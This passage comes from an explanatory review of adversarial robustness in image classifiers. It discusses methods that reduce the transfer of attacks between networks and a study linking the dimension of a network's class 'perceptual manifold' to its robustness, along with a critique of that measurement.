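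The defence therefore has to change how the models respond to altered inputs. Wiedeman and Wang's penalty on correlated features reduced transfer with hardly any loss of accuracy, so it meets the first two requirements, the fourth, and half of the third. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes a later method, LAFED, that also makes networks' learned representations less similar. Neither approach gives reason to expect an individual network to resist a white-box attack.

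### Shrinking the set of images a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, hold a different property responsible. They consider all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat", and call this set the network's perceptual manifold. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $x$, the set is

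$$PM_c = \{x : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

People would accept only a tiny fraction of all possible images as cats. If the set of images that a network classifies as cats extends in almost every direction, any image, including a photograph of a dog, is close to one in that set. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this is why small perturbations can change a network's classification, and that a network can't become fully robust until its set for each class has about as few dimensions as the natural images in that class.

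To measure the dimension, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident that the image shows a cat. They repeat this up to a million times and calculate how much the resulting images vary in each direction. If the variances are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, the effective number of dimensions is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

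Three equal variances give $d$ = 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the sets had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network's sets and about 20 for the photographs. The sets in an ImageNet ResNet-50 had more than 130,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions. CLIP's sets were just as large for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

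A simplified model shows why the dimension could matter. If the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, a random image's average squared distance from it includes the term $(D-d)/6$, so every added dimension brings the set closer. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from a few dimensions to all 3,072. An attack of 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3, so the model doesn't explain why the set comes within reach of a normal attack. In real networks, however, the measured distance did fall towards zero as the dimension rose.

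Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robustness under AutoAttack. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and those sets were farther from random images. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. Even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the sets had about 250 dimensions per class, roughly 25 times as many as the photographs have. In one of them, which withstood attacks on 71% of images, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and some images that began as noise ended up looking like those animals.

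However, the relation is loose. Another network withstood attacks on 43% of images, although its sets had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions. A network can evidently become much more robust while its sets remain enormous by human standards.

The measurement only partly meets the first requirement because it closely resembles an attack, following the network's gradients from noise to a chosen label. Salvatore and colleagues avoided networks with gradient masking because sampling them would have taken much more computation. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the final images will also stay close to the starting noise, which varies in every dimension. A figure near 3,072 may then mostly reflect how little the noise had to change.

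The study doesn't test the second requirement, because nobody trained a network specifically to lower the dimension. Adversarial training might reduce the dimension and the success of attacks independently. A developer who tried to lower the dimension directly would also have to prevent the network from simply scaling down its scores. In a classifier with two labels, a score difference of 4 gives a confidence of 98%. Halving all the scores reduces this to 88%, below the threshold, without changing any answer. The measured set would shrink, but the same attacks would still work.

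Transfer needs a further explanation, because two networks could each have a "cat" set that passes close to every dog photograph, but at different points, so an attack on one would miss the other. Salvatore and colleagues didn't test whether networks with smaller sets share fewer attacks. An experiment could test this by training networks that differ only in a penalty on the sets' dimension, keeping their confidence on ordinary images equal, and attacking each network directly and through surrogates trained with the same penalty.
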